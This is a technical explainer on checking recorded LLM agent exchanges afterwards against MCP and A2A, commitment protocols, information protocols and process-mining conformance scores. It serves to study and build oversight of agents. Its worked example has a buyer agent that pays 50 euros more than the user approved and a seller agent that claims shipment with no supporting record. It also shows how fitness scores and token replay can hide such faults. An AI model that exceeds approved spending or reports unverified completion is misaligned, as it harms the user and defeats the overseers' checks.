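# Checking agent conversations against interaction protocols after the fact

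## What an agent log contains and what it means to break a protocol

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Such agents now buy goods, query company databases and pass work to other firms' agents, and the software around them usually keeps a record of the exchange. Checking after the fact means comparing that record with the rules the agents had to follow and the promises they made. Most of the techniques are older than language models. Researchers on multi-agent systems worked out how to infer obligations from messages, process mining compares companies' event records with their intended procedures, and market supervisors search trading records for forbidden conduct. Much of what language-model agents do consists of free text, so before a rule about payments or approvals can apply, someone must decide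 which sentences and actions count as a payment or an approval.

### From single steps to a trace

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's usual working cycle. The agent receives a goal as text, writes a plan, acts through a tool, reads the outcome and plans again. A tool is any outside function the agent may use, such as a database search or a payment service. The model produces only text, so it invokes a tool by writing a short structured snippet, typically in the data format JSON, with the parameters the tool needs. This snippet is a tool call, and the tool's output is a tool result. A message goes to another agent or a person and can contain anything from a filled-in form to a paragraph of prose.

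Each recorded step of this kind is an event. The ordered events of one run, or of one case such as a single purchase, make up a trace, and a log is a collection of traces. Real traces often hold more than messages and tool calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also includes retrieved documents, memory operations, intermediate claims and final answers. It distinguishes what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports that outcome. A tool result or a false item in an agent's memory can influence what the agent does without justifying it. A bare sequence of events mainly shows what happened, and it may be unreliable even for that if someone has edited it. The survey found few reports of traces protected against tampering.

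### What the two main protocols specify

For checking, an interaction protocol is the set of rules that define which messages and actions are allowed or required between agents, and under what conditions. Computer scientists also use "protocol" more broadly, for rules about the format, sequence and meaning of messages. Earlier agent languages tried to standardise some of the meaning too. KQML, from the early 1990s, labelled each message with an operation such as "ask" or "tell", and its successor FIPA ACL let agents mark a message as a request or a proposal, as Sander and colleagues recount. The two standards that language-model agents use most today standardise less of the meaning.

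The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. A server offers tools, and the client software around the model requests a list of them. Each entry has a name and a schema, which formally describes the arguments the tool accepts, including their types and which ones are required. To use a tool, the client sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a malformed request produces a protocol error, while a tool that runs but fails, for example because a date is in the past, returns an ordinary result with an error flag set to true.

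A July 2026 revision made logs harder to interpret afterward. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), it removed sessions, so the protocol no longer links one tool call to the next. A server that needs continuity, for example to maintain a shopping basket, issues an identifier that the model must include in its later calls. To reassemble one purchase from a busy server's log, a reader must follow these identifiers or the shared trace identifiers for which the same revision documents a convention. If a reply breaks off midway, the client must resend the request under a new number, so two payment calls in a log may be two payments or one payment and a retry. Under the specification, clients should log tool use for audit, but they are not required to.

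Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, governs communication between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a file, usually at a fixed web address, that lets agents discover one another by describing what an agent can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of delegated work, a Message is one turn of communication about it, and an Artifact is what the work produces. A task has one of nine states. Four are final (completed, failed, cancelled, rejected), two mark a pause for input or authorisation, two mark work as submitted or begun, and the ninth is a placeholder for "unspecified". The protocol also has rules about order that depend on these states. For example, an agent that receives a message for a finished task must return an error.

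By design, an A2A client sees the other agent's card, the task and its states, but not that agent's tools, memory or plans. The stored history of a task may also be incomplete. Under the A2A specification, the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the history, and clients may not rely on messages for critical information. Each message has an identifier, the sender's role and the content, but no field for the time it was sent. A task's status has only an optional time field. Checking a rule with a deadline therefore depends on the timestamps that the recording software adds.

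State names can also be misleading. An MCP extension for slow jobs lets a server answer a call with a task that the client polls until it ends. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines "completed" to include tool calls that returned an error, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both protocols, confirms this definition for the July 2026 version. A check that relied only on the state would count a failed carrier booking as a success.

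### A purchase with two faults

The following small trace serves as the running example. A user has asked a buyer agent to obtain some goods from a seller agent.

| Event | When | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | before payment | Buyer agent requests 10 units |
| 2 | before payment | Seller agent quotes 400 euros, shipping within 3 days of payment |
| 3 | before payment | User approves 400 euros |
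| 4 | day 1 | Buyer agent pays 450 euros |
| 5 | day 3 | Seller agent writes "shipped" |
| – | day 6 | The log closes with no carrier record |

The buyer agent paid 50 euros more than the user approved, and the seller agent claimed to have shipped the goods although the log contains no carrier record to support the claim. Neither fault necessarily violates MCP or A2A. The payment is a valid tool call because the schema requires a number and 450 is a number. The schema could set a fixed ceiling on that number, but it cannot refer to what this user approved in this conversation. The seller's message is also valid, since "shipped" is valid text.

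In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) make a related complaint that MCP and A2A specify transport and discovery but don't guarantee that a deal negotiated over them is efficient or resistant to manipulation. It would be unfair to call this a defect, since neither standard is meant to judge the deals made over it. But conformity to either one is therefore weak evidence of good conduct, and the rules worth checking have to come from somewhere else, such as a contract, a company policy or the agents' own promises.

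### Format, order, data and meaning

A check can address four layers of an exchange, and the purchase log comes out differently at each.

Format concerns whether each event has the required fields and whether any amount is a number. Software can check this one event at a time, and all five events would pass if suitably encoded. Order concerns the sequence of events. This log would also pass a check that looked only at the order of event types, because the quote follows the request, the approval precedes the payment and the claim of shipping comes last.

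The overpayment appears at the data layer, where a check compares amounts, identities and dates across events. The check has to find the approval that belongs to this payment and then compare 450 with 400. The comparison is trivial once the two events are linked and the rule is clear, but the protocols supply neither the link nor the rule. Although A2A can pause a task for authorisation, AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. If the user meant "400 plus delivery", a payment of 450 might be in order. A program can enforce the approved amount as a limit only after someone has written that rule down.

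Meaning is the hardest layer to check. It covers whether a sentence creates a promise, whether that promise is later kept, and whether a statement is true. The seller's quote reads as a promise to ship within three days of payment (technically, a commitment), and "shipped" reads as a report that the seller has kept it. The word "shipped" doesn't prove that a parcel left the building. Confirming that requires a second source, in this case the carrier. Because A2A hides the seller's own tool calls, the seller might have a carrier record that never reaches the buyer's log. A checker can therefore conclude that the claim lacks support in this log, but can't tell from that whether the seller lied.

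An auction experiment by Albayaydh and Zhao shows how much results at the meaning layer can differ from those at the other layers. They gave language-model agents private valuations for an item and ran 30 auctions with each of two models, under rules that made honest bidding the best strategy. Every auction gave the item to the right bidder. One model bid its exact valuation in all its trials, while the other did so in 3.3% of its trials, though its bids were usually close. The researchers could detect this difference because they had assigned the valuations, whereas the log of a real auction would normally contain only the bids.

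Before a check can work at the layers of order, data or meaning, each raw message or tool call needs a category that a rule can refer to, such as "payment" or "approval". Assigning these categories is called event typing. It is easy for a tool named "pay", but errors in typing free text can go unnoticed. In the same study's bargaining trials, a first pass made unstructured conversation look much worse than structured negotiation at reaching a deal, partly because of errors in the program that detected agreements. After the researchers audited the program's output, the measured success rate for the same unstructured conversations was about 97% for one of the models, against 100% with structure.

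### Before, during and after the run

Engineers can look for violations at three points. The first is the design stage, when they examine the rules before any agent runs. The standard technique is model checking, which takes a formal description of the system and searches the runs it allows for one that breaks a stated property, for example one in which money moves before anyone has approved it. If the search is exhaustive and finds no such run, the property holds for every run the description allows. That result applies to the actual agents only as far as the description matches their behavior, and a language model that takes instructions in prose may do things the designer never wrote down.

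A live check tests events during the run. Albayaydh and Zhao put such a filter between negotiating agents to test each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other side received it. They gave up proofs about all possible runs so that the filter would be light enough to keep up with the conversation. The great advantage of a live check is that it can block actions. With the right rule, it would have stopped the 450 euros from leaving the account. But it can use only events that have already happened.

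Suppose the rule is that a carrier record must follow every payment. A missing record on day 2 doesn't show a violation. If the rule sets a three-day deadline, a live monitor with a reliable clock can report a violation when day 4 ends, without needing the finished log. If the log closes on day 3, the verdict under that rule is "undecided". Without a deadline, a monitor can't report a violation while the case is running, because the record could still arrive. Only the end of the case establishes that it never did, and this is the one kind of verdict that strictly needs a finished log.

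Checking after the fact also lets an investigator compare the buyer's, seller's and carrier's logs, when no single agent had all three during the run, and apply a rule that nobody had thought of when the purchase took place. However, the check happens too late to stop the payment.

### Always, earlier and later

Rules about order or timing are called temporal rules, and three phrases are enough to state most of them. "Always" means at every event in the trace. "At some earlier time" means at some event before a given one, and "at some later time" means at some event after it.

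Combining the first two gives "always, if there is a payment, then at some earlier time there was an approval". A program can check this rule in one pass from the top of the log. It records the approval at event 3, finds that record when it reaches the payment at event 4, and passes the log. If the rule is tightened to require "an earlier approval of at least the amount paid", the program must also store the approved amount, and event 4 fails because the payment is 50 euros too high. Later events cannot undo that failure. If the user agrees to the extra 50 euros on day 2, the rule is still broken, although the user may no longer mind.

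To check the forward-looking rule "always, if there is a payment, then at some later time, within three days, there is a carrier record", the program opens an entry at event 4 and closes it if a carrier record follows in time. Event 5 closes the entry only if whoever classified the events accepted a seller's own statement as a carrier record. Otherwise the entry is still open after three days, and the purchase log breaks the rule. A trace with no payment satisfies both rules automatically, so a long list of passes may only show that the rules seldom applied.

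### Two error rates

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. The detection rate is the share of actual violations or attacks that it flags, and the benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Measuring either one requires knowing independently which runs were bad, so researchers usually plant faults or have people label the runs. A run can also break a rule without hurting anyone, as may happen when a buyer agent pays a minute before it obtains approval. Flagging such a harmless run raises the benign firing rate even though the agent broke a rule.

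A check's detection rate and benign firing rate need to be read together, since a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The share of flagged cases that are real violations also depends on how common violations are. Suppose 20 of 2,000 purchases contain a real violation, and a check has a detection rate of 90% and a benign firing rate of 5%. It catches 18 of the 20 violations but also flags 99 of the 1,980 harmless purchases, so an auditor who opens all 117 flagged cases finds a real violation in about one of every six or seven. If only 2 of the 2,000 purchases contained a violation, the same check would produce about 100 false alarms and catch at most two real violations.

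## Theory: judging agents by the commitments their messages create

The seller agent in the purchase log broke a promise only if its quote was a promise. In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), Chopra, Christie and Singh point out that a "quote" can be an offer to sell or merely the last trading price on a stock exchange. Someone therefore has to define what each message commits an agent to before anyone can check whether the agent kept its commitments.

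KQML and FIPA ACL defined a message's meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions. To "inform" another agent of a fact, the sender had to believe it and intend the hearer to believe it too. According to *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026), the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that no third party can verify such a definition, and that a standard is of little use if nobody can test compliance with it. A buyer cannot inspect the beliefs of another firm's agent, and the vendor may treat the agent's design as a trade secret. An outsider can see only behaviour, chiefly messages. Singh therefore proposed defining a message by the public commitments it creates between the parties. Under this definition, an offer commits the seller to deliver if the buyer pays, whatever the seller privately intended.

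### Six things that can happen to a commitment

The standard way to check such obligations against a record comes from *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* by Venkatraman and Singh (1999). They write a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that agent x, the debtor, commits to agent y, the creditor, that condition p will come true. G is the context, usually the system or institution whose rules govern both agents. The condition can concern another commitment, as when a shop commits to promising delivery to anyone who pays. Venkatraman and Singh call this a metacommitment, and they treat a protocol as essentially a set of metacommitments plus a list of what each message does.

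Six operations change who owes what:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example from a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor, usually by a message to the creditor | The commitment comes into force | Seller offers to ship on payment |
| Discharge | Debtor | The condition has come true and the commitment ends | Seller ships the goods |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws, and the rules may impose a new commitment instead | Seller backs out and owes a refund |
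| Release | Creditor or context | The commitment ends without success or failure | Buyer calls off the order |
| Delegate | Debtor or context | Another agent becomes the debtor | Seller passes the order to a partner shop |
| Assign | Creditor or context | Another agent becomes the creditor | Buyer redirects the goods to a sister company |

A commitment ends if the debtor cancels it or the creditor releases the debtor from it. A debtor who cancels may owe something in return, while a released debtor owes nothing, so a checker that finds "the order is off" in a log has to identify who wrote it.

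Most operations on a commitment need only one message. Delegating and assigning involve three parties, so Venkatraman and Singh require a message to each of the other two. If the seller delivers to the old creditor just as that creditor is assigning the claim to someone else, the old creditor must forward the delivery. The main results below depend on these rules.

Delegation also has a looser everyday meaning that would change a verdict. In the 1999 scheme, the original debtor drops out and the new one answers to the creditor. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that assign supporting work to others but keep their own obligation. If a helper fails, the agent that assigned the work closes the broken agreement and may find a replacement. A log that contains only "I've passed this to the warehouse agent" fits both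 meanings, but which agent is to blame for a late parcel depends on the meaning used.

### The fish market

Venkatraman and Singh demonstrate their method on an auction. An auctioneer names a price for a bucket of fish, and the bidders answer yes or no, with silence counting as no. If exactly one bidder says yes, that bidder gets the fish. If nobody does, the auctioneer lowers the price, and if several do, the auctioneer raises it.

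An auctioneer who names a price commits to sell at that price if exactly one bidder accepts. A bidder who says "yes" commits to pay that price on receiving the fish. Handing over the fish and the money discharges these commitments. Saying "no" changes no commitments and only coordinates the bidding. Two metacommitments cover exceptions. The context releases the auctioneer from the offer if at least two bidders say "yes", and releases the bidder from paying if the fish are spoiled.

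In the sample run, the auctioneer asks bidders B1 and B2 for 50, and both decline. The auctioneer then asks for 40, B1 says yes, and the fish and the money change hands. To check this run, an observer takes the messages it sent or received and puts them in causal order using vector clocks, which are counters carried by each message. The observer translates each message into its operation on commitments and tests the result against the protocol, which is written in a temporal logic called CTL. This is model checking applied to a recorded run instead of a design, so nobody needs to see how the agents work inside.

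Some messages, such as the answers from B1 and B2 to the same price, have no causal order between them. A naive checker would have to try every order in which such messages could have occurred, and ten mutually unordered messages have 3,628,800 possible orders. Venkatraman and Singh proved that a checker can reach the correct verdict without trying them all. Their message rules ensure that the message creating a commitment always causally precedes the one that finally resolves it, so every possible order keeps the two in that sequence.

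An agent that has only part of the record can sometimes reach the same verdict on a protocol requirement as an auditor who sees every message. Let M be the model built from everyone's messages and Mₐ the model built from the messages that agent a sent or received. If a sees every commitment that a requirement p mentions, then Mₐ satisfies p exactly when M does.

The proviso affects the two sides of the auction unequally. Suppose B1 says yes to 40, receives the fish and doesn't pay. The auctioneer is the creditor of B1's promise. It received the yes, sent the fish and would have received any payment, so its own record is enough to show that B1 broke the promise.

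Suppose B1 says yes to 40, gets nothing and hears a new price of 45. The auctioneer was free to raise the price if B2 also said yes, but broke its offer if B2 said no. B1's record is the same in both cases. In the sample run, B1 sees only four of the seven messages that precede the delivery, which are the two prices it heard and its own two answers. B1 may well learn that the offer no longer stands, but it can't tell whether the release was justified, because that depends on B2's answer to the auctioneer, which B1 doesn't see.

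If B2 shares its record, the question can be answered. Venkatraman and Singh extended their theorem to groups of agents. A group that pools its messages reaches the correct verdict if its members together see all the relevant commitments. In a real fish market, each bidder already has the combined record because everyone shouts, but agents that exchange private messages over the internet have to ask each other for it.

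All of this assumes that the network delivers every message, perhaps late, and that agents don't forge their timestamps. Venkatraman and Singh left the problem of agents that fake messages or deny receiving them to future work. They also assumed that a proxy makes each agent follow the turn-taking rules and, less explicitly, that an agent sends a discharge message only when the condition is true. That last assumption matters most for agents that report on their own work in prose.

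Even when all the method's assumptions hold, one run that breaks the protocol proves that the system that produced it doesn't satisfy the protocol, but clean runs can't prove that an agent is reliable, because it may still misbehave under other circumstances. For example, a buyer agent that kept its commitments in fifty purchases may still break one when the seller's page contains a persuasive request for a tip.

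### Who can convict whom in the purchase log

Later work splits a commitment's condition into an antecedent and a consequent. *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Chopra, 2009) writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes true. This form suits the seller's quote, which promises shipping within three days if the buyer agent pays. The seller owes nothing until the buyer pays. After payment, the promise is broken once it is too late to ship on time, which in this example is the end of day 4.

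Read literally, the quote commits the seller to ship on payment of 400 euros, but the buyer agent paid 450. A program that tests for equality would report that the seller never had to ship. The antecedent therefore has to be a payment of at least 400 euros.

The buyer agent never says "I promise to spend no more than 400", so the user's approval creates a commitment only if the agent's operator has already set a rule that the agent must keep to whatever limit the user approves. That rule is a metacommitment, which the user invokes by approving 400. Without it, a payment above 400 breaks no commitment, though most people would call it wrong.

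| Commitment | Where it comes from | Who sees the decisive events | Verdict when the log closes on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer agent owes the user: spend at most 400 euros | Standing rule plus the approval in event 3 | User sees the approval, seller sees the payment, buyer agent sees both | Broken on day 1 |
| Seller agent owes the buyer agent: ship within 3 days of payment of at least 400 euros | Quote in event 2; payment activates it | Both see the quote and the payment; only the seller and the carrier see a parcel leave | Depends on what counts as shipping |
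| Seller agent owes the buyer agent: the statement "shipped" is true | Event 5 | Seller and carrier | Open |

The overpayment has the same structure as the bidder's problem in the fish market. The user is the creditor but doesn't see the payment unless a receipt arrives. The seller sees the payment but not the approval. Only the buyer agent sees both, and it is the one at fault. The user and the seller, or the user and the bank, could establish the breach by pooling their records. The seller has no complaint of its own, because nobody promised it a payment of exactly 400.

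The verdict on the shipping promise again depends on whether the checker accepts "shipped" in place of a carrier record. Venkatraman and Singh model a discharge as a single message from debtor to creditor, so a checker that applied their scheme directly would accept the seller's message and close the commitment on day 3, within the deadline.

If an auditor accepts the message "shipped" as discharging the seller's commitment to ship, the seller is still liable for the truth of that message. Singh and Chopra distinguish practical commitments, to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, to the truth of a claim. The charge against the seller therefore changes from failing to ship to making a false statement, which is harder to prove. An auditor can report a missed deadline because the log lacks a required record. To show that "shipped" was false, the auditor needs evidence about the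 parcel, which the log doesn't contain.

### Protocols that let each party check the others

A company could try to avoid such questions by prescribing a fixed sequence of request, quote, acceptance, payment and shipping. The purchase log would then fail the check because the buyer agent paid without sending a separate acceptance, even though this harmed no one. Pınar Yolum and Munindar Singh introduced commitment machines in the early 2000s to remove this rigidity. A commitment machine specifies a protocol by the commitments the parties hold at each stage and leaves the order of the messages largely open.

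Singh and Chopra illustrate the idea with a bookshop. An offer commits the merchant to supply the book on payment, an acceptance commits the customer to pay on delivery, and a rejection releases the merchant. Delivery and payment can then come in either order. An agent complies if it fulfils its commitments, either itself or through someone else. An auditor therefore gets fewer false alarms over harmless reordering, but the check won't detect violations of an order that matters, such as approval before payment, unless someone has turned that rule into a commitment.

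A protocol's flexibility doesn't help a creditor that can't see whether the debtor performed. Singh and Chopra call a protocol transparent if every party can verify the compliance of those who owe it something. They also distinguish compliance from alignment, which means that the debtor recognises every commitment the creditor believes it is owed. If the seller agent's developer meant the quote as information and the buyer's developer read it as an offer, the two agents are out of alignment, and no one can tell from the log who is right.

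*Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) examines when parties can check one another. At a shop counter, the customer and shopkeeper both see the money and goods change hands. When a courier delivers to the customer's home, the shopkeeper doesn't see the delivery and so can't tell whether their own promise has been kept. The paper calls a protocol strictly verifiable if the parties can observe both the events that activate each commitment and those that fulfil it. In the delivery example, this would require the shopkeeper to accompany the courier, so the paper also defines weak verifiability, under which a party may rely on a claim by someone it trusts.

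The main result is that two protocols can each be verifiable, even in the weak sense, while their combination is not. For example, an insurer might promise a buyer compensation if a parcel reaches the depot damaged, while in a separate courier protocol only depot staff see the damage. The insurance protocol passes the test on its own because the damage is not one of its events. Once the two are combined, the promise may take effect without the buyer ever learning of it. This is a problem for anyone who builds a workflow from separately certified parts, as companies tend to do when they connect agents from several vendors.

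The remedy is to add a message for every relevant event that some party can't see. The designer picks a participant who can see the event to report it to the others. Each report is a dialectical commitment, so its sender is liable for its truth, and the parties agree beforehand to treat the report as if they had seen the event themselves. A courier's tracking page works this way. Baldoni and colleagues proved that adding these messages restores weak verifiability, provided that some participant sees each such event and everyone agrees to treat reports this way.

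They acknowledge the drawback that a commitment now counts as satisfied once the creditor accepts that it is, whether or not the debtor fulfilled it. Who makes the added claims therefore matters as much as whether anyone makes them. In their example, a courier with a separate role makes the claim, but in the purchase log the debtor makes it, and the buyer has no better evidence unless the carrier also reports.

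Liu proposes to stop debtors from declaring their own commitments fulfilled. Each party would hold a ledger of commitments, and an entry such as "this obligation is fulfilled" would become final only when the other party countersigned it. The seller's "shipped" would remain a proposal until the buyer agent agreed, perhaps after checking the tracking page. The exchange between parties is still a design, and a careless buyer agent could countersign a false entry.

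### Information protocols

BSPL, a protocol language that Singh developed, does not prescribe a message order. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) explains it with a purchase protocol of four messages: a request for a quote, the quote, and then either "buy" or "reject". Each field in a message is marked "in", "out" or "nil". The sender must already know the value of an "in" field from earlier messages. An "out" field gets its value from this message, so the sender must not already know one. The value of a "nil" field must still be unknown to the sender when it writes the message. One field is a key that links all messages of the same purchase.

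These markings determine the order of messages indirectly. The seller can't quote before it knows the item, because the item is an "in" field of the quote. "Buy" and "reject" both fill the same "out" field, so a buyer that has sent one can't send the other. No field may have two values within one purchase, so if purchase 10 began with a ball, a quote for a hat under the same number is invalid.

Kiko is software that enforces these rules. An adapter sits between an agent's decision-making code and the network, and gives the code partly completed messages that would be legal to send. The code fills in what it chooses, and the adapter checks the result before sending it. The adapter also checks incoming messages for consistency. Christie and colleagues proved that agents built this way reach only states the protocol allows, whatever the decision-making code does and even if the network loses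 or reorders messages. The check requires only the protocol and an agent's message history, so an auditor could also run it on a stored log.

Whether that test would catch the 450 euros depends on whether the specification marks the amount as "in" or "out". In the Kiko purchase, the price is an "in" field of the "buy" message. The quote has already set it to 400, so a "buy" at 450 is invalid. Chopra and colleagues present a simpler purchase in which the payment message carries the amount as an "out" field. The buyer agent supplies that number itself, so 450 is as valid as 400.

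The user's limit is harder to express. Christie and colleagues show a buyer, Bob, who seeks Alice's approval for his purchases, but the approval is a separate protocol, and only Bob's code connects it to the purchase. If Bob's code bought the item before Alice answered, both histories would still be valid. To make the adapter block this, a designer would have to write a purchase protocol that includes Alice and requires her approval as an "in" field.

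Contradictory records don't always indicate misconduct. Chopra and colleagues test protocols with Tango, a tool that searches the possible runs for conflicts. In a deliberately faulty purchase protocol, it finds a run in which the buyer and seller both fill in the field "paid" at the same moment. Each obeys the rules as it sees them, but their combined log is contradictory.

Information protocols can't check whether a "shipped" status is true. The status is an "out" field in the shipping message, and the seller may write whatever it wants there. In Chopra and colleagues' approach, the protocol determines which messages are legal, and commitments capture what they mean. Another of their tools, Cupid, which they list as a beta version, translates commitments into ordinary database queries over stored messages. This is nearly a ready-made procedure for checking a log afterwards.

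### Where the free text goes

All these methods work only if events have already been typed correctly, which is far from certain when agents write prose. Several designs from 2026 are meant to make the typing step smaller.

The most drastic option is to remove prose from agents' messages. In *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026), agents share a knowledge graph, a database of items and the relations between them, and send each other commands to search or update it. Each type of message creates a stated commitment. A request commits the receiver to return the result or an error, and an "inform" message commits the sender to the claim that its result is in the graph. The receiver, or an auditor with the log and the graph's starting state, can check that claim by rerunning the search.

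The test used 500 questions about maintaining a hydraulic press and compared these agents with agents that had the same models and database but wrote to each other in ordinary language. Accuracy rose from 67% to 90%, and the share of claims without support in the graph fell from 23% to 2%. The share of reasoning steps that someone could verify from the message log rose from 42% to 100%. A single agent with direct access to the graph also reached 100% on verifiable steps, so the gain comes mainly from removing the prose between agents.

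The system still takes the user's question as free text. A language model picks out the items in it, and a program links each one to the most similar entry in the graph if the similarity exceeds 0.85. If a link is wrong, every later step can be correct and still concern the wrong bearing. G2CP misdiagnosed three of 21 real maintenance cases, one of them because the phrase "intermittent noise" was too vague to link. Replaying a search also doesn't show that the graph is right. Technicians who reviewed the test graph corrected 127 errors in it, and one of the agents can add relations that it infers from past repairs. For the purchase log, a G2CP check could confirm that the seller's database contains the entry "shipped". That is better evidence than the seller's message alone, but it doesn't show that the parcel was sent.

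*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also inspects the world in which the agents act. Two agents in the video game Minecraft divide a job, such as making a table to order. One proposes in a compact code what it will do and what its partner should do next. A compatible pair of proposals creates two commitments. The sender must deliver the materials, and the receiver, once it has them, must finish the work. The software reads the agents' inventories to confirm the handover, which provides the kind of delivery evidence that the purchase log lacks without a carrier record. It records the handover as an event, so the evidence remains after the receiver uses up the materials.

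Zhu and colleagues measured fulfilment separately from success at the original task and showed that the two can differ widely. In one test, they gave the agents wrong information about who was supposed to do the crafting. The agents fulfilled all 403 commitments they formed and delivered the product to the right place, but none of the 480 trials satisfied the original task because the wrong agent had done the work. In another set of runs, the agents started from written task descriptions. Of the 2,198 failures that occurred after a commitment had formed, 2,181 came from faithfully carrying out the wrong assignment and 17 from faulty execution. An auditor who checked only whether the agents kept their commitments would have passed nearly all of these failures, because a model had misread the description when turning it into an assignment, before there was any commitment to check. The tests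 also used two agents, reliable messages and an unchanging world that software could inspect at any time, conditions that are rare in commerce.

Most agents will keep communicating through chat, where even the basic operations on commitments are easy to get wrong. For example, a model can create a commitment it can't keep by promising something that requires a tool it doesn't have. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies such promises. They are as binding as any others, but the log contains no failed action because the agent never attempted one.

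Models also mishandle releases from commitments. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models in a scripted workplace chat where the assistant has promised a team member to do something, such as book a room once an agenda is final, and someone then calls it off. Under the rule in the commitment literature, the cancellation counts only if it comes from the creditor (the person to whom the assistant made the promise), someone the creditor has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises. Without a policy that spelled this out, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69% of runs after the creditor cancelled it, often after acknowledging the cancellation. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did that, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague with no authority to cancel told it to.

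Like the model, a log checker must decide whether a message releases a commitment, and it will reach wrong verdicts if it treats every "don't bother" as a release. Wei and colleagues found that having the agent keep a written ledger of its commitments stopped four of five models from acting on promises that the creditor had already released. With a one-paragraph policy on who may release what, 49% of the responses by the model gpt-6-luna were fully correct, and adding the ledger raised this to 83%. Such a ledger would also give an auditor typed entries, though the agent under audit would have written them.

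## Theory: measuring how far a log departs from a process model

Checking a log against commitments or information protocols gives a verdict on each promise or message. An auditor with thousands of runs may also want to know how closely each run followed the intended procedure and where it deviated. Process mining has methods for this, which return a list of mismatches and usually a score.

### The event log and the Petri net

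In process mining, an event log is a table where each row is an event with at least a case, an activity and a time. *Federated Conformance Checking* (Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst, 2025) uses a manufacturer's purchasing records, where the order number identifies the case. In the purchase log, each order is a case and the activities are request, quote, approve, pay and ship. The seller's message "shipped" counts as "ship".

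The process model is typically a Petri net, a diagram with circles called places and squares called transitions. Places hold tokens, and most transitions stand for activities. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place the transition has an arrow to. The positions of the tokens show how far the case has got.

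A net for the purchase can be a simple chain. One token starts before "request", and each activity moves it one place along until it rests after "ship". Nets can also represent parallel work. In Rafiei and colleagues' purchasing net, sending the order puts a token in each of two places, one for the goods and one for the invoice. The goods and invoice may arrive in either order, but payment requires both. Some transitions, called silent, move tokens without matching any recorded activity, for example to skip an optional step. A designer can draw a net from a policy or contract, or software can learn one from earlier traces.

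### Token replay

Token replay runs a trace through the net and counts tokens, as Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, describe. The program counts the starting token as produced. For each event it fires the transition of that name, adding the tokens it removes to the consumed total c and the new ones to the produced total p. If the transition can't fire, the program inserts the tokens it needs and counts them as missing (m). At the end it consumes the token in the final place and counts any tokens left elsewhere as remaining (r). The fitness of the trace is

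fitness = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

Suppose the buyer agent had paid before the user approved, so that the trace ran request, quote, pay, approve, ship.

| Step | What happens in the net | p | c | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A token appears before "request" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Request | Fires normally | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Quote | Fires normally | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Pay | The place after "approve" is empty, so the program inserts a token and fires | 4 | 3 | 1 |
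| Approve | Fires, leaving a token that no payment will use | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ship | Fires normally | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| End | The program consumes the final token; the one after "approve" remains, so r = 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The fitness is ½ (1 − 1/6) + ½ (1 − 1/6), or about 0.83. The missing and remaining tokens are both between "approve" and "pay", where the fault is.

For a whole log, the program adds up the four counts over all traces, then applies the formula. If 99 purchases fit perfectly and the hundredth is the one above, the log scores about 0.998. An auditor who looked only at that score would be unlikely to suspect that anyone had paid without permission.

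Token replay has a known weakness called token flooding: inserting missing tokens can leave extra tokens in the net, which can make later deviations look legal. Suppose the buyer agent pays too early, receives the approval and then pays a second time. The second payment consumes the token that the late approval left behind, so the program again counts one missing and one remaining token. Because the trace is longer, its fitness rises to 0.86, and the agent that paid twice scores better than the one that paid once. Berti and van der Aalst propose ways to identify such superfluous tokens.

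The score also depends on how the net is drawn. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding one silent transition can change it. In the purchase net, adding a silent transition before "request" would raise the score for the early payment from 0.83 to 0.86 without changing the rules or the agent's behaviour.

### Alignments

An alignment matches the trace step by step to a complete run of the model. (Elsewhere, "alignment" can mean that two agents agree on what they owe each other.) A synchronous move pairs an event in the log with the same step in the run. A log move is an event with no matching step in the run, and a model move is a step in the run with no matching event in the log. The standard cost function assigns 0 to synchronous moves and silent steps, and 1 to every other move. The best alignment has the lowest total.

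For the early payment, one of the best alignments is this:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log** | request | quote | pay | approve | – | ship |
| **Model** | request | quote | – | approve | pay | ship |

This alignment contains one log move and one model move, so it costs 2. A second alignment inserts an approval before the payment and treats the recorded approval as surplus, which also costs 2. Alignments have no move for swapping two events, so a single reversal counts as two errors.

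Analysts convert the cost to a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the worst case. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) describes that case as a trivial alignment in which the trace and model have nothing in common. This alignment deletes every event and then inserts a complete run of the model.

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of the worst-case alignment)

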